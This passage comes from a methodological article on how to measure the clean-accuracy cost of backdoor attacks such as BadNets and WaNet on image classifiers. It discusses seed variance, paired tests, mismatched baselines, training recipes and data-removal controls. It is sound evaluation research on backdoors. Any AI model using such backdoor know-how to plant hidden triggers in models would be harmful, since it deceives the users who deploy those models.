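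Reports disagree as much on GTSRB. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), a paper on selecting clean training images, gives means and standard deviations, apparently for GTSRB and over five runs.

| Source and network | Clean baseline | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran, PreAct-ResNet18 | – | – | – | 98.97 | 99.27 |
| Do and colleagues, PreAct-ResNet18 | 99.72 | – | – | 99.12 | 98.90 |
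| BackdoorBench (2022), PreAct-ResNet18 | 98.46 | 97.56 | – | – | 97.23 |
| *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* | – | 97.82 ± 0.70 | – | 97.44 ± 0.61 | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, WRN-16-1 | – | 96.39 | 96.44 | 94.61 | – |

The last row has no clean baseline, but results for other attacks on the same network give a rough idea of it. The WRN-16-1 scored 98.80% under Narcissus, a clean-label attack, and 98.65% under DataFree. A clean WRN-16-1 would presumably do about as well. If so, BadNets and the blended attack lowered accuracy by more than two points here, and WaNet lowered it by about four. On a larger network, Do and colleagues found a drop of 0.60 points for WaNet.

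### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the pictures a network might meet, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a network classifies a share *p* of all such pictures correctly, its score on *n* test images has a standard error of

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The BackdoorBench baseline of 93.65% on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.24 points. If the errors of two networks were unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √2 times as large, and the 95% margin would be about twice that standard error. The table gives both figures for the PreAct-ResNet18 baselines from the 2024 edition.

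| Dataset | Clean baseline | Standard error of one score (points) | 95% margin for a difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.65% | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.97% | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| GTSRB | 98.11% | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.81% | 0.49 | 1.4 |

By this calculation, a one-point drop on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet would be indistinguishable from no drop at all. But the calculation is too pessimistic, because the clean and backdoored networks take the same test. A blurry frog that looks like a leaf will probably defeat both of them, and an image that both get wrong has no effect on the drop. The drop depends only on the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. Let *b* be the number that only the clean network gets right, and *c* the number that only the backdoored network gets right. Then

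clean-accuracy drop = (*b* − *c*) / *n*, with a standard error of about √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

Suppose a clean network makes 635 errors on the CIFAR-10 test set, a backdoored one makes 695, and they have 435 errors in common. Then only the backdoored network misclassifies 260 images (*b*), and only the clean one misclassifies 200 (*c*). The drop is 60 images, or 0.60 points, with a standard error of about 21 images, or 0.21 points. That is 2.8 times the standard error, which is fairly strong evidence of a real difference. If the errors are treated as unrelated, the standard error is 0.35 points, and the same drop looks like possible noise.

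McNemar's test, the usual paired test for two classifiers, requires both classifiers' answers for every image, so readers can't apply it to a table of accuracies. They could apply it to the networks that Wu and colleagues offer for download.

### Training the same network again

The random seed used in training sets the network's initial weights, the order of the images and how each image is cropped or flipped. Two runs that differ only in their seed therefore produce different networks.

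Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, measured how much results vary between training runs by training a clean nine-layer ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths.

| Training length | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 epochs | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 epochs | 0.15 | 1.4 |

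Networks trained for 64 epochs averaged 94.42% accuracy, and two such runs typically differ by about 0.2 points. A reported drop of 0.2 points between one clean and one backdoored network is therefore very weak evidence that the attack affects clean accuracy. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, found larger variation among 500 seeds on the same dataset. Scores around 90.5% were as common as scores around 91.0%, so a half-point difference could come from the seed alone, even if neither seed was unusually good or bad.

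Jordan then tested whether the higher-scoring networks are really better by splitting the test set in half and checking whether runs that did well on the first half also did well on the second. After 64 epochs, the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second. He estimates that with unlimited test images, the networks' accuracies would have a standard deviation of just 0.033 points. Nearly all of the variation between fully trained runs comes from chance differences in how they do on particular test images.

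The errors are also almost independent of one another. A run that gets one difficult image wrong is no more likely than other runs to get a second one wrong. In that case, the variance between runs depends only on how often each image defeats the network:

variance of the error rate = (1 / *n*²) × the sum of ε(1 − ε) over all test images

Here ε is the share of runs that misclassify a given image. An image adds the most to the variance when half the runs misclassify it, and nothing when all or none do. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points after 64 epochs, and the measured value is 0.149.

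By Jordan's figures, two clean runs should disagree (one right, one wrong) on about 420 of the 10,000 images. In the paired test, the standard error of the difference between them is then √420, or about 20 images, which gives a 95% margin of 0.4 points instead of 0.7. For fully trained networks, this margin already covers variation between seeds, so no further allowance is needed. A backdoored network may disagree with a clean one on more than 420 images, which would widen the margin.

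This reasoning doesn't hold when training is short. Jordan estimates that after four epochs the networks' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.52 points, so some runs produce better networks than others. A paired test could therefore correctly conclude that two networks differ in true accuracy even when neither has a backdoor.

Backdoored networks may not always be as stable as Jordan's clean ones. The GTSRB standard deviations of 0.70 for BadNets and 0.61 for WaNet are far too large to come from chance errors on individual images. With an accuracy of 97.82% on 12,630 images, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.13, so some of those BadNets runs must have produced considerably worse networks than others.

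A single bad run could account for most of the spread in BadNets accuracy. If four of five runs had the same accuracy and the fifth was 1.6 points lower, the standard deviation would be about 0.7 points. The four good runs would average about 98.1%, close to the 98.06 ± 0.08% that *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* reports for the label-consistent attack. Whatever the cause, a paper that ran BadNets once in this set-up might report an accuracy more than a point away from another paper's. WaNet's mean is 0.38 points below BadNets', but with five runs each the standard error of that difference is about 0.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

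Backdoors don't always make clean accuracy vary more between networks. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of the eight WaNet networks that Nguyen and Tran trained with different warps varied no more than that of Jordan's clean networks.

A researcher would need about four clean and four backdoored networks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.3 points if the standard deviation across runs is 0.15, but about 85 of each if it is 0.70. A second paper titled *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues' 2025 review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, recommends repeating runs and reporting a measure of their spread. In the review's ten trials of each defence against BadNets on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half.

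### Baselines from elsewhere

Most of the differences in the two tables of reported accuracies are too large to come from noise of a few tenths of a point, but a mismatched baseline can easily explain them.

Zhu and colleagues give no clean baseline for PreAct-ResNet18, but BackdoorBench and Do and colleagues each report one for the same network and dataset. The next table shows the drops, in points, that each baseline would give.

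| Attack | With the BackdoorBench baseline (93.90%) | With the baseline of Do and colleagues (94.82%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.41 | 1.33 |
| Blended | −0.49 | 0.43 |
| WaNet | 1.46 | 2.38 |
| Input-aware | 0.92 | 1.84 |

Changing the baseline moves the clean-accuracy drops for BadNets and the input-aware attack across the one-point threshold, and turns the blended attack's gain into a loss. None of these eight figures measures the backdoor's effect, because neither baseline was trained with the same recipe as the backdoored models.

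The problem is larger on CIFAR-100. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) reports 67.2% clean accuracy for a BadNets network, and Zhu and colleagues report 73.14% for theirs. Compared with the BackdoorBench baseline of 70.97%, the first figure is a drop of 3.8 points and the second is a gain of 2.2 points.

Baselines can also differ within a paper. Zhu and colleagues list 91.19% for the clean WRN-16-1 on CIFAR-10, but the ten per-class accuracies they print for a clean network on that dataset average 91.09%. The two should match because the test set has equal numbers of each class. The figures may come from different runs, and the 0.10-point difference is well within the variation between seeds.

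"Clean accuracy" doesn't always refer to the same measure. In *Lite-BD* (2026), a paper on a defence that transforms images before the network classifies them, it means accuracy on clean images after they have passed through the defence. A reader who took it for the undefended network's accuracy would wrongly attribute the defence's side effects to the backdoor. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) applies BadNets, blended and WaNet triggers in a framework that deliberately lowers the attack success rate, so its networks aren't equivalent to those in other papers that use the same attack names.

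### Training recipes

The training recipes behind these numbers differ, even though the same datasets and attacks recur often. The table shows three of the recipes, where the learning rate is the step size of each weight update.

| Source | Network for CIFAR-10 | Network for GTSRB | Initial learning rate | Epochs, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, main experiments | WRN-16-1 | ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 200 and 200 |
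| *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026), BadNets and WaNet | ResNet-18 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 0.01 | 100 and 50 |
| Sha and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 0.001 | 200 and 200 |

The initial learning rates differ by up to a factor of 100. Sha and colleagues used BackdoorBench's code, so two papers can use the same code with different training settings. They also list GTSRB images as 48 by 48 pixels, while the other two use 32 by 32. *Lite-BD* uses VGG-11, an older and simpler network, for GTSRB.

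The learning rate alone can change clean accuracy by several points. Sha and colleagues' defence fine-tunes a backdoored network with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. For a CIFAR-10 network backdoored with the blended attack, with a tenth of the clean data available, raising the peak rate from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced clean accuracy by 3.8 points, from 91.9% to 88.1%. The effect on training from scratch could be quite different, because fine-tuning starts from weights that already work.

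Training length affects the drop when it differs between the clean and backdoored networks. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* trains the input-aware attack's classifier and trigger generator together for 75 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 25 on GTSRB, but uses 100 and 50 epochs for its other attacks. A clean network trained on the BadNets schedule would therefore get twice as much training on GTSRB as the input-aware network. The difference may not matter if both networks have converged, but the only way to be sure is to train a clean network on each schedule.

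Augmentation has the largest effect. When Jordan removed it, the average accuracy of his CIFAR-10 networks fell from 94.42% to 87.5%. Few researchers would compare a network trained with augmentation to one trained without it, but a smaller difference in augmentation could still affect accuracy more than a backdoor that causes a half-point drop.

Augmentation can also hide the trigger. The usual four-pixel shift may have hidden BackdoorBench's white 3-by-3 square, whereas Jordan's recipe shifts each image by at most two pixels and would never push the square completely out of view. Two papers could therefore use the same square, poisoning ratio and network but find quite different drops for BadNets because their maximum shifts differ by two pixels.

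### Choosing the best result

Many training scripts test the network after every epoch and keep the version with the highest score. When researchers use the test set for this, as Chen and colleagues did, the highest score is partly luck. Choosing the best of ten independent runs with Jordan's standard deviation of 0.15 would raise the score by about 0.23 points on average. Versions from neighbouring epochs are similar, so choosing among ten of them would usually add less, though a high learning rate near the end of training makes scores vary more.

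Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy distorts the reported drop most when researchers do it for only one of the two networks. If they compare the best checkpoint of the backdoored network with the final checkpoint of the clean one, the drop looks smaller than it is. The reverse makes it look larger. The safest method is to choose checkpoints using images held back from the training set, and to use the test set only once.

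An attacker gains very little by training many backdoored networks and delivering the one that scores highest on the attacker's own test images, because this selects for luck on those images. Jordan's split-half result suggests that almost none of the advantage would carry over to a user's private validation set.

Selective publication can also make the average reported drop smaller than the true one. Suppose an attack has a true drop of 0.5 points, many groups each measure it with one clean and one backdoored network, and their results have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If only the groups that found a drop below 0.5 points published, the average published drop would be about 0.34 points, even though no individual paper contained an error.

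How often this happens is hard to determine because unpublished results can't be counted. Some selection is documented, though. TrojAI released only networks above its accuracy requirement. Wu and colleagues excluded methods from BackdoorBench if they had too many settings to reproduce easily, or if their results varied even when the settings stayed the same. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it excludes the attacks whose drops are most likely to differ between papers.

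According to the 2025 *SoK*, only about 48% of the defences at the AI conferences it covers, and 39% at the security conferences, have reported clean accuracies, compared with 65% and 80% for attack success rates. Some of these defences only detect backdoors and leave the network unchanged, so their authors had less reason to report clean accuracy. The review also notes that many authors omit the attack success rate measured with no defence in place. Without it, a small drop in clean accuracy means little, because the trigger may not have worked.

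### The clean images that poisoning removes

Part of a drop can also come from training on fewer clean images rather than from learning the trigger. Zhu and colleagues replace clean images with poisoned ones, so at a 10% poisoning ratio their CIFAR-10 networks train on 45,000 clean images, while the clean baseline trains on 50,000.

A third network can separate this cost from the rest of the drop. One removes the images that the attacker would have poisoned and trains on the remaining clean images alone. The drop then splits into two parts:

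clean-accuracy drop = (full-data baseline − reduced-data network) + (reduced-data network − backdoored network)

The first bracket is the drop in accuracy from removing clean images, and the second is the drop from adding the poisoned ones. The reduced-data network should train on exactly the clean images that the backdoored network sees. It should also get the same number of weight updates, since 45,000 images give 10% fewer updates per epoch than 50,000. Each network should be trained with several seeds, because both drops are likely to be small.

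Jordan ran an experiment close to the first half of this control, though not to study backdoors. He removed a fixed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and average accuracy fell to 87.5%, the same as without augmentation. The error rate rose from 5.58% to 12.5%, a factor of 2.24, which is about the square root of five. These two points therefore fit a rule in which the error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images.

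If that rule holds for smaller cuts, losing 10% of the images would raise the error rate by about 5.4% in relative terms. Two data points can't establish such a rule, and some of the loss in Jordan's experiment may come from fewer weight updates. But each additional image usually helps less than the one before, so removing the first 10% should lower accuracy by less than an eighth of the 6.9 percentage points that Jordan lost by removing 80%, or less than about 0.9 points.

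The next table applies the square-root rule to data-poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10, assuming that BackdoorBench also overwrites the images it poisons. The figures are in percentage points.

| Network and attack | Poisoning ratio | Measured drop | Estimated cost of the missing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench PreAct-ResNet18, blended | 10% | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| BackdoorBench PreAct-ResNet18, blended | 5% | 0.23 | 0.16 |
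| BackdoorBench PreAct-ResNet18, BadNets | 10% | 2.58 | 0.33 |
| WRN-16-1 of Zhu and colleagues, BadNets | 10% | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| WRN-16-1 of Zhu and colleagues, blended | 10% | 0.89 | 0.48 |

In BackdoorBench, missing images could account for most of the drop under the blended attack, but they explain very little of the drop under BadNets. The rest of the blended-attack drop is a tenth of a point or less, too small to detect with single runs. On the WRN-16-1, missing images could account for more than half of the drop under either attack.

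WaNet may leave fewer clean training images than the other attacks when researchers run it as a data-poisoning attack. Nguyen and Tran's attacker can warp different images on each pass through the training data, but Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only alter the dataset before the victim trains on it. They still include WaNet's noise images, so 30% of the dataset is warped, and a third of the warped images have the target label.

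The square-root rule predicts a drop of 1.7 points on the WRN-16-1 if the 30% of images that are warped are useless for learning the ordinary task, and 0.5 points if only the 10% with wrong labels are useless. The measured drop of 1.48 is between the two, so the shortage of plain images could explain all of it. The shortage could also explain why the drop is about three times the 0.50 that Do and colleagues found with the original code. This explanation is only plausible, because the networks also differ.

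Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation for drops in clean accuracy at higher poisoning ratios. With their defence in place, clean accuracy fell for WaNet once the ratio passed 30%, and for the input-aware attack once it passed 40%. They note that at a 50% ratio, the extra images leave only 30% of the dataset unmodified for WaNet and 40% for the input-aware attack.

Some clean-label attacks poison every airplane in the CIFAR-10 training set. A network trained only on the remaining images would have no airplanes to learn from and would lose about nine points of accuracy without any backdoor, so nearly all of the drop would be attributed to the missing data.

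A variant of the control could test whether weak triggers lower accuracy because the poisoned images act as mislabeled clean images. The researcher would relabel the same 5,000 selected images as the target class but leave out the trigger. If a BadNets network with a tiny trigger were about as inaccurate as the network trained with these trigger-free images, the wrong labels would explain its drop in accuracy. If the BadNets network were much more accurate, it must have used the trigger to distinguish most of the poisoned images from clean ones.
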